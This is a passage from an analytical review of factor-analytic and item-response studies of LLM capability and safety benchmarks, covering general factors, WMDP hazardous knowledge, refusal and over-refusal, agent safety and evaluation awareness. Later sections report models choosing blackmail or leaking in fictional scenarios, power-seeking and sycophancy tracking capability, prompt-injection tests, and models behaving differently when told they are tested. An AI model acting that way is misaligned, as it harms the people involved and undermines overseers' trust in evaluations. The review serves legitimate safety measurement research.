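In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten harder and more recent benchmarks. Parallel analysis gave a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Two of the ten benchmarks test agentic competence. Terminal Bench, in which a model completes tasks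 through a command line, had a loading of 0.83, and τ-Bench, in which it uses tools while talking to simulated users, had a loading of 0.82.

Squaring these loadings shows that the general factor explains about 70% of the variance in Terminal Bench and 67% in τ-Bench. The rest might include an agentic ability common to both, but an analysis of this set of benchmarks could easily miss it. Even if the two tests shared all of their remaining variance, it would form a component with a variance of only about 0.64. A parallel analysis of principal components would discard that component, because the second component of random data has a variance above 1. A single-factor result from ten very different benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against a separate ability that only one or two of them test.

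Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors. They named each factor after its main tasks, with help from two language models. The names include long-document comprehension, specialist question answering, and social and ethical judgment. Many of the tasks are similar, such as several tests of summarising or of reading long passages, and three or four similar tests are enough to form a factor. A shorter battery with one test of each type could not have produced the same eight factors.

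The rule for keeping factors was also lenient. Maimon and colleagues used two criteria together, the old rule of keeping any factor with a variance above 1 and a target of 85% of the total variance. With 44 tasks and only 60 models, random scores would produce well over a dozen components with a variance above 1, and the largest would have a variance of a little over 3. The old rule therefore does little to exclude factors that arise by chance. When they left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the remaining models were all in the original sample. Some factors are also weakly defined. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgment factor is 0.38, whereas the main tests of general language understanding load on their factor at about 0.8.

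They also assumed that the factors do not correlate with one another, which rules out a general factor above them. This choice matters because an analyst can rotate a set of factors without changing any of the correlations they predict. Here are two descriptions of one invented battery of reading and mathematics tests:

| | General factor | Reading versus mathematics | Reading skill | Mathematics skill |
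|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of reading tests | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Loadings of mathematics tests | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Both pairs of columns describe test scores that correlate at 0.80 within a subject and 0.48 between subjects. In the first description, a general factor explains 64% of the variance and a contrast between the subjects explains 16%. In the second, two separate skills explain 40% each and there is no general factor. No amount of data on these tests could favour one description over the other. An analyst who reports eight uncorrelated skills may therefore have divided a general factor among eight columns.

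*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six factor structures, using results from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It analyses answers to individual questions, whereas most other studies use one score per benchmark. The structures include a single factor for all the benchmarks, a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark, and a bifactor model. The paper tested each one on answers held out from the fitting. Given one right and one wrong answer, the single-factor model rated the right one as more likely to be right about 90% of the time. The bifactor model and the model with six unrelated factors both reached 95%, but the unrelated factors imply that different benchmarks do not correlate at all, and that model fitted the observed correlations worst.

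Hardy and colleagues therefore preferred the bifactor model, with one group factor for each benchmark. As a check, they assigned the questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the factor models, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. Much of the variation left after removing the general factor therefore cuts across benchmarks, and may come from how the leaderboard runs its tests as well as from abilities.

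They also ranked the models by the general factor. This ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor can thus describe a whole population of models well and still leave the order of the top models uncertain, and those are the models that dangerous capability evaluations mostly concern.

### How much of the general factor is size

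Several of these studies also measured how closely their factors correlate with model size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the parameter count correlated with comprehension at 0.70, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.49. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and their general factor, so size explains about 29% of the factor's variance. The relation flattens out for larger models, and the rank correlation is somewhat higher, at 0.62. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores the amount of training text, which may differ greatly between two models with 7 billion parameters.

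Hardy and colleagues report a figure of 0.97 for the general factor and size, but it measures something else. It is the reliability of a slope,

R = β² / (β² + τ²),

where β is the average effect of size and τ² is how much that effect varies. A value of 0.97 means that larger models score higher on the general factor with great regularity, whoever submitted them. It does not mean that size explains 97% of the differences between models.

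The same analysis found an ability that size hardly affects. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. After the general factor accounted for what IFEval shares with the other benchmarks, a tenfold increase in size lowered the remaining IFEval factor by 0.08 and raised the general factor by 1.05. Using a chat template, the formatting that goes with instruction tuning, raised the IFEval factor by 1.82. Some of that increase may be an effect of format, but it still clearly shows that developers can change a score without making a model larger or more capable in general.

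*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which regards the general factors in earlier studies as proxies for size, finds the same fault in the work of computer scientists who predict performance with scaling laws. A simple scaling law for a benchmark score b and an amount of training computation c is

b = σ(β log c + α),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues replaced log c in this formula with principal components of benchmark scores. They used 77 models and seven benchmarks, and their first component explained about 80% of the variance. The thesis objects that this component is again mostly a measure of scale. Principal components also absorb the peculiarities of the benchmarks that happen to be in the sample, which makes them worse at predicting new ones.

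The thesis proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores. It tests this model on leaderboard results from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model does not include the dominant factor that ordinary factor analysis produces. It fits better on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicts scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

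The improvement in prediction is the more persuasive result because it does not depend on how the factors are labelled. The dominant factor's disappearance is harder to interpret because the statistical model would also remove a real general ability that grows with scale, as residualising on size would.

### Release date and the fall of the general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks a similar question about time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks, which are MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Among these 19 models, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance.

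To remove the effect of general progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed the residuals. The lines explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The residuals still correlated at 0.71 on average, and their first component explained 77% of their variance. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. The general factor in these data therefore reflects much more than release date.

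The rise and fall in the title concern the first component's share of the variance. The models' scores kept rising throughout. On four benchmarks (the main five without GPQA Diamond), the share by period was:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

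Krakauer attributes the fall to diverging designs, as developers began to build models that reason at length before answering or specialise in code. The samples are too small to establish this. According to the paper's parallel analysis, even if scores on four benchmarks were unrelated, a sample of seven models would produce a first component explaining 64% or more of the variance about one time in 20. A sample of four models would do so more often. The last row of the table is therefore consistent both with no general factor and with one that has hardly weakened.

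Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models for a significance test and relies more on the two middle periods. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. These shares correspond to average correlations between benchmarks of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks and seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.99 around the first value and from −0.09 to 0.95 around the second. Averaging over ten pairs narrows these intervals only a little, because every pair involves the same seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the models less room to differ and could have lowered the correlations by itself. When all the periods are pooled, the first component's share on four benchmarks never drops below 90%.

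Some of the paper's other correlations use even less data, because the analysis includes any pair of benchmarks if at least five models have scores on both. With five models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99.

Krakauer also concludes that getting better at one kind of task comes at the expense of another. After the first component is subtracted from the five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. But the subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero for every model. If they have equal variance v and average covariance c, the variance of their sum is 5v + 20c. When the sum is exactly zero for every model, this variance is also zero, so the average correlation c/v is −0.25.

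After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, both far above −0.25. This may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work, though parallel analysis never retained a second component.

### A second dimension that follows the developer

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the index has to adjust for how difficult each benchmark is. The curve from item response theory can do this if it describes whole benchmarks instead of single questions. One number per model is then enough to predict its score on every benchmark, and the errors in these predictions show how much the single number leaves out. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the scores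 predicted from the index match the real ones very well.

In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component has positive and fairly even weights but explains only about half the variance, compared with 90% for the five benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis. The number of tests accounts for little of this gap. If all tests correlated at 0.875, the first component would explain 90% of the variance with five tests and 88% with thirty. The variety of the tests probably matters more, since this set includes games, spatial puzzles and computer-aided design as well as exams. The true share may be lower than half, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which tends to make data look more orderly than they are.

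The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It has high weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a desktop computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. None of the agentic benchmarks that define it are among the 12 with the largest weights in the first component. This may be because agentic competence is partly separate from general capability, or because few models had taken those tests and many of the scores were therefore estimates.

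Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. The second component is mild evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, the general factor would partly reflect competing companies' similar priorities. A dangerous capability could then improve separately from the others whenever one developer's training happened to favour it, and a factor analysis of earlier models would not predict this.

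### What the benchmarks leave out

These batteries contain almost no tests of situational awareness, self-reasoning or deception. The two most varied sets include tests of agentic competence, but Krakauer's main analyses leave out SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because only about a fifth of the models had a score on it. Burnell and colleagues caution that the result of any factor analysis depends on which tasks it includes. Adding more models cannot reveal a factor that no test in the battery measures.

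Of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to a test of deception, but it is not very close. A model that repeats a popular myth may have learned it as fact, and it gains nothing from the error. The evidence also conflicts on whether TruthfulQA measures something distinct. Its scores were almost interchangeable with arithmetic scores in HELM's 2023 data, but Maimon and colleagues place it among the tasks that add the most new information to their battery. Most of the other benchmarks measure a model's best performance, so a strong general factor among them is no reason to expect one among propensities.

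There is a little evidence on how unfamiliar tests relate to standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. One part, a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may measure something separate or may just be noisy. The puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, but only six models had scores on both. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2 and none of the other five reached 10%, so that correlation depends heavily on one model.

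Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual ability that models have not seen in training, and checking whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. A high correlation would favour the deep world, because no developer would have worked on that ability separately. Tests of self-reasoning are a plausible candidate, since customers do not pay for self-reasoning as they pay for coding. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, which may include published papers about such tests.

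## What correlations among safety benchmarks show

Safety benchmarks are more closely related to dangerous capabilities than general benchmarks are, because they cover hazardous knowledge, refusal of harmful requests and behavior such as power-seeking. Researchers have run them on enough models to correlate the scores with general capability and with one another.

### Safety scores and general capability

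Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Safetywashing*. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense. They calculated each model's capabilities score from the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance. They then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw scores, between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

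| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
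| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. Because a higher score here means fewer correct answers, the negative correlations mean that more capable models tend to answer more of these questions correctly.

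The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Another test that correlated at 0.675 with each of them would correlate at about 0.81 with their average, because averaging removes much of what is specific to each one. All three parts of WMDP reach that level, so in these data a test of hazardous knowledge behaved like one more capability benchmark. Training computation predicted the biology score slightly better, at −0.91.

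Sycophancy and power-seeking are propensities, and both were worse in more capable models. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the MACHIAVELLI correlations as low. They were looking for benchmarks on which a developer could pass off a more capable model as a safer one, which requires a positive correlation. But a test can re-measure general capability whether the correlation is positive or negative, and both correlations exceed the 0.4 cut-off in absolute value. The power-seeking correlation is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.72 to −0.09 across 26 models.

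### Slope and the choice of models

A correlation shows how consistently a safety score changes with capability, but not by how much. The slope of the line through the scores shows that:

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores),

where spread means standard deviation. Suppose two tests both correlate at 0.8 with capability, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and 1.5 on the other. A model one standard deviation more capable than average will score about 12 points above average on the first test and 1.2 on the second. If a developer has set a threshold on each test, a more capable model is much more likely to cross the first.

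Ren and colleagues mention slope in a diagram but rank benchmarks by correlation. The commenter nostalgebraist questioned this choice under their LessWrong summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Nostalgebraist argued that once the correlation is known, the slope adds only the variance of the scores, so the paper should either report that variance directly or use the slope alone. The co-author adamk replied that they had focused on correlation to have one standard measure for every benchmark, and agreed that variance was the more natural way to put the point. Adamk added that if scores barely vary between models, a targeted safety technique will usually have a noticeable effect even when the correlation with capability is high.

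Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. Later models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, as unlearning experiments try to do, the correlation for WMDP could change sign. The co-author accepted that the correlations depend on the sample and suggested computing them among models trained by similar methods.

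The summary also distinguishes benchmarks that researchers try to improve on from "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability and are not the focus of the analysis. Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities are diagnostic. The WMDP results are directly relevant to them, but the results for ETHICS or TruthfulQA are much less relevant.

### Agreement within and between concepts

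Safety tests that correlate highly with general capability may still disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examined agreement between tests using 53 models from 31 families and 56 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 17 tested four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. The study dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, then averaged the correlations separately for benchmarks that shared a concept and for those that did not.

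Tests of the same capability concept agreed fairly well, but the average correlation between tests of the same safety concept was 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many of the correlations were near zero or negative. The gap was wider among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so the disagreement does not come from weak, outdated models. It may come from the concepts themselves, since two sound tests of "bias" can measure different things if their designers had different kinds of unfairness in mind.

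The capability concepts had the opposite problem, showing convergent validity but not discriminant validity. Excluding summarisation, benchmarks of different concepts correlated on average as highly as benchmarks of the same concept (a difference of 0.00). A model's rank on a reasoning test therefore predicted its rank on a knowledge test as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test.

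Some safety concepts were also hard to tell apart from capability. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, though by an average of only 0.04. One of the bias tests, BBQ, shows how this can happen. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons carelessly. BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15.

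Refusal tests reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests reward it for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Scores on the two correlated at −0.42 on average, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The two scores are therefore not interchangeable, but they may not reflect separate traits, because a single tendency to refuse every suspicious request would also produce a negative correlation.

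The study did not remove general capability before comparing concepts, but it suggests that later work could do so by residualising each benchmark on the first component. That might reveal concepts that general capability now hides, although the average difference of 0.00 gives little reason to expect large ones among the capability tests. The study also left out multi-turn tasks to save computation, which is a more serious limit for dangerous capabilities. None of its benchmarks requires a model to pursue a goal over many steps, maintain a false story or use tools.

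### Format and scoring

The invented example of awareness and deception tests was based on the assumption that a shared format could matter more than a shared ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* contains two real comparisons of this kind.

The clearer example concerns bias, where several benchmarks score gender and race separately. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were, on average, 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks, so the benchmark's design largely determined which models looked biased.

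The second comparison covers tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The study used regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses that must match a reference answer exactly, and free responses graded by another language model. Sharing a format had a weight of 0.275, and sharing a concept had a weight of 0.138. When the study grouped formats only by whether a model graded the responses, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and the weight for concept fell to about zero.

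The second pair of figures is less impressive than it looks, because dividing these benchmarks by grading method is almost the same as dividing refusal tests from everything else. Only refusal tests use a grading model, and all but one of them do. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, whose scores grouped with those of other multiple-choice tests. It correlated at 0.50 with logic problems from a law-school entrance exam. A format effect would produce this pattern, but this is only one benchmark, and picking the safer of two printed options may not be the same ability as refusing a request in conversation.

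Even when the format stays the same, the scoring rule can decide whether a test measures capability. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and what turns out to be correct. For a single stated probability it splits into two parts:

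Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p),

where p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yet their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, and the whole difference comes from accuracy. Across chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy. With a score that includes only the calibration error, the correlation was 0.20.

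### What single questions add

Item response theory takes into account which questions a model got right, which a total score leaves out. Its basic curve, introduced earlier for capabilities, is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is a model's ability and b is a question's difficulty. The steepness a is called the question's discrimination because it sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a safety test, "success" usually means a safe response. Suppose two models with abilities of 1 and −1 answer a question of difficulty 0. They succeed 73% and 27% of the time if a is 1, but 95% and 5% of the time if a is 3, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of which model gave it when a is 3.

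The analyst knows none of these values in advance. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table of successes and failures most probable. Because it estimates difficulty separately from ability, it can compare models that answered different questions. How much a question reveals about a model's ability is

information = a² · P(1 − P),

which is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. A question that a model passes 99% of the time gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes half the time.

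This matters for safety tests because so many models score near the top. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The differences among these models depend on the few questions that any of them failed. The biology part of WMDP had the most uneven questions of the six benchmarks, so a small share of its questions accounts for most of the separation between models.

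The method can also test whether two benchmarks measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* fitted a simpler version, in which every question has the same discrimination, to each pair of benchmarks. It did this twice, once with a single ability score per model and once with a separate score for each benchmark. It then compared how often each fit gave a higher probability to a success than to a failure on held-out answers.

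| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Adding a second ability to the model hardly improved prediction for reasoning and knowledge, which agrees with the ranking results. The gain was large for refusal and over-refusal, but some of it may reflect the tests being scored in opposite directions instead of two traits. A single ability in this model can only raise the chance of success on both tests, so it cannot represent one tendency that helps on refusal and hurts on over-refusal. The study reversed its privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason, but apparently not its over-refusal scores.

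Even on one benchmark, models' responses can be too varied for a single ability to explain. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension could not account for models' responses to HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The analysis could not establish what the additional dimensions represent. Its comparison of developers used only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and those models are related to one another.

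### How many dimensions of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) combined these tools on a larger scale in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data, allowing the factors to correlate.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%, whereas a single factor explained 75% in the ten general benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed. The positive manifold, the pattern in which all abilities correlate positively, does not hold here either. A higher score always means better performance by the benchmark's own standard, but the eight sets of abilities correlated at only 0.10 on average, and some pairs had strong negative correlations.

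Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test at the opposite end of the same factor, were between −0.67 and −0.77. This supports the view that refusal and over-refusal are largely one tendency scored in opposite directions. If the three benchmarks were averaged, the effects of strictness would partly cancel out. If a suite had more refusal tests than over-refusal tests, a model could raise its average by refusing more of everything.

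The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The truthfulness factor may partly reflect general capability, since TruthfulQA helps define it and Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores closely tracked capability. The eight benchmarks include no capability test that could check this.

The third factor, contextual harm, correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness and has the weakest support. Only two benchmarks define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so "contextual" is an odd label for it. These are also the only benchmarks in the set whose scoring relies on matching strings of text in the response, and that shared method could produce such a factor even if the two measured no common trait. Statistical criteria also give conflicting results, with one version of parallel analysis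 supporting three factors and another supporting two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat only the existence of at least two dimensions as robust.

The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which factor each belonged to. Five of the eight are nominally tests of refusing harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, shares a factor with TruthfulQA. Two developers who chose different benchmarks from these five to represent "refusal" could rank models quite differently.

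All these analyses assume that models behave in tests as they usually do. Item response theory offers a partial check, because a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones is giving an unlikely pattern of answers for its overall ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check flagged at least 80% of the runs where models were told to be cautious on some questions, but only 35% of those where they were told to be cautious on all of them. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the runs that the check missed. These models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch.

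### Where hazardous knowledge falls

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, includes the capability tests that the eight-benchmark analysis lacked. It covers 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. It uses a version of item response theory in which each model has several abilities, for example

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

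where a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly a question depends on each ability and d measures how easy it is. The program had no information about which benchmark was supposed to measure what. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, and it found them again whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis.

Most jailbreak tests correlated with the safety dimension at about 0.9 in absolute value, and much more weakly with reasoning. The sign of a dimension is arbitrary. WMDP correlated at −0.89 with reasoning and at a statistically insignificant 0.21 with safety. Its correlation with reasoning was stronger than that of four of the six benchmarks Ai2 chose to measure reasoning, including GPQA and MATH. BBQ, the bias test, also correlated strongly with reasoning, at 0.85.

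The split matches the distinction between capability and propensity. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model agrees to help, while WMDP mostly measures what it knows, and knowledge of hazardous biology is part of knowledge of biology. Two independent studies with different models and methods have found that general capability accounts for most of the variation in WMDP scores. In Ai2's data the share is about 79%, the square of the 0.89 correlation.

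This figure may be too high for some purposes. WMDP and several of the reasoning benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so part of the correlation may come from format. The models in the sample also vary widely in general reasoning. If the spread were half as large, as it might be among the leading models of one year, the share would drop to about 49%. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might have produced different dimensions.

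Refusals, by contrast, weaken the observed correlation between WMDP scores and capability. When *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions, the model refused 666 of them, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A capable model with strict safety training can therefore score poorly even if it knows the answers. To measure what such a model knows, an evaluator first has to find a way around the refusals.

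### Agents and small samples

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly consist of single prompts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The fourth, AgentDojo, had results for only five models.

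Across 18 models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised on R-Judge had almost no correlation with its safety on AgentHarm (+0.02). With only the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64. This looked like a trade-off, and it would have been easy to explain why models that raise fewer false alarms are readier to do harm.

The first figure, −0.64, was not strong evidence because it came from only seven models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.94 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what two unrelated tests would produce.

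The R-Judge measure's correlation with MMLU, the general knowledge exam, also fell, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. But 18 or 20 models are too few to establish that a correlation is zero. The interval around the +0.02 estimate runs from about −0.45 to 0.48, and leaving out a single developer's models moves the estimate to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

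R-Judge also shows again how much depends on scoring. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. It gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models scored. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. An evaluator using F1 could conclude that R-Judge measures general capability, while another using the second measure could conclude from the same answers that it measures something else.

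One correlation held up after Wang and colleagues controlled for general capability using MMLU and GPQA. Among 19 models, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks in ordinary chat. Models that were more compliant than their capability predicted in one format tended to be more compliant in the other too, which is the pattern a specific trait should produce. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 when whole developers are resampled, and it can include zero depending on how two models without AgentHarm results would have scored. The trait is willingness to help with harm, which is a propensity rather than a capability. AgentHarm measures it imperfectly because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

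### Capability and misaligned behaviour

Wang and colleagues also placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions by each model. Mistral Large chose to blackmail or leak in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

Among 21 models, general capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding this behaviour (95% interval −0.85 to 0.09), so more capable models tended to behave worse. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. On the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). The evidence that capability relates differently to the two outcomes is stronger than the evidence that more capable models behave worse, because the interval for the difference excludes zero and the interval for −0.44 does not.

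They then added 19 newer models, for a total of 40. Among all 40, the correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. The interval for the change also includes zero, so the data don't establish that the relation has weakened. But they don't support a general rule that capability makes models either more or less likely to misbehave. In the larger sample, capability accounts for about 3% of the variation in models' ranks, compared with about 79% of the variation in WMDP scores in Ai2's analysis.

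Noise explains little of this difference. The blackmail and leaking scenarios correlated at 0.54 with each other, which implies that their combined score has a reliability of about 0.70. Spearman's correction for noise in that score would strengthen the correlation of −0.16 only to −0.19. The two scenarios are only modestly correlated, however, so a model that refuses to blackmail may still leak.

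The developer seems to matter more than capability. Among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided misconduct in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues attribute about a third of the remaining variation in misconduct, and over half of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance, to differences between developers. The relation between capability and conduct also differed by developer. More capable models behaved better among eight from OpenAI (a correlation of 0.59) and worse among four from Mistral (−1.00), though four models are too few to say much about Mistral. Developers differ in safety training, data and much else, and comparing finished models cannot show which difference is responsible.

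## Whether tests of situational awareness and self-reasoning agree

The benchmarks covered so far hardly test situational awareness. The most direct evidence on it comes from studies that give the same models several tests of one ability and check whether the tests rank the models alike, as convergent validity requires. Most of these studies concern evaluation awareness, because researchers can easily collect examples of tests and ordinary use and ask a model to tell them apart.

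### Six measures of one ability

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some experiments covered only a few of the models.

The main test uses 500 chat transcripts that Needham and colleagues assembled in 2025, some from evaluations and some from real use. Each model rates how likely each transcript is to come from an evaluation. Its score is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation above a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

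Instruction tuning mattered more than model size. It raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.07.

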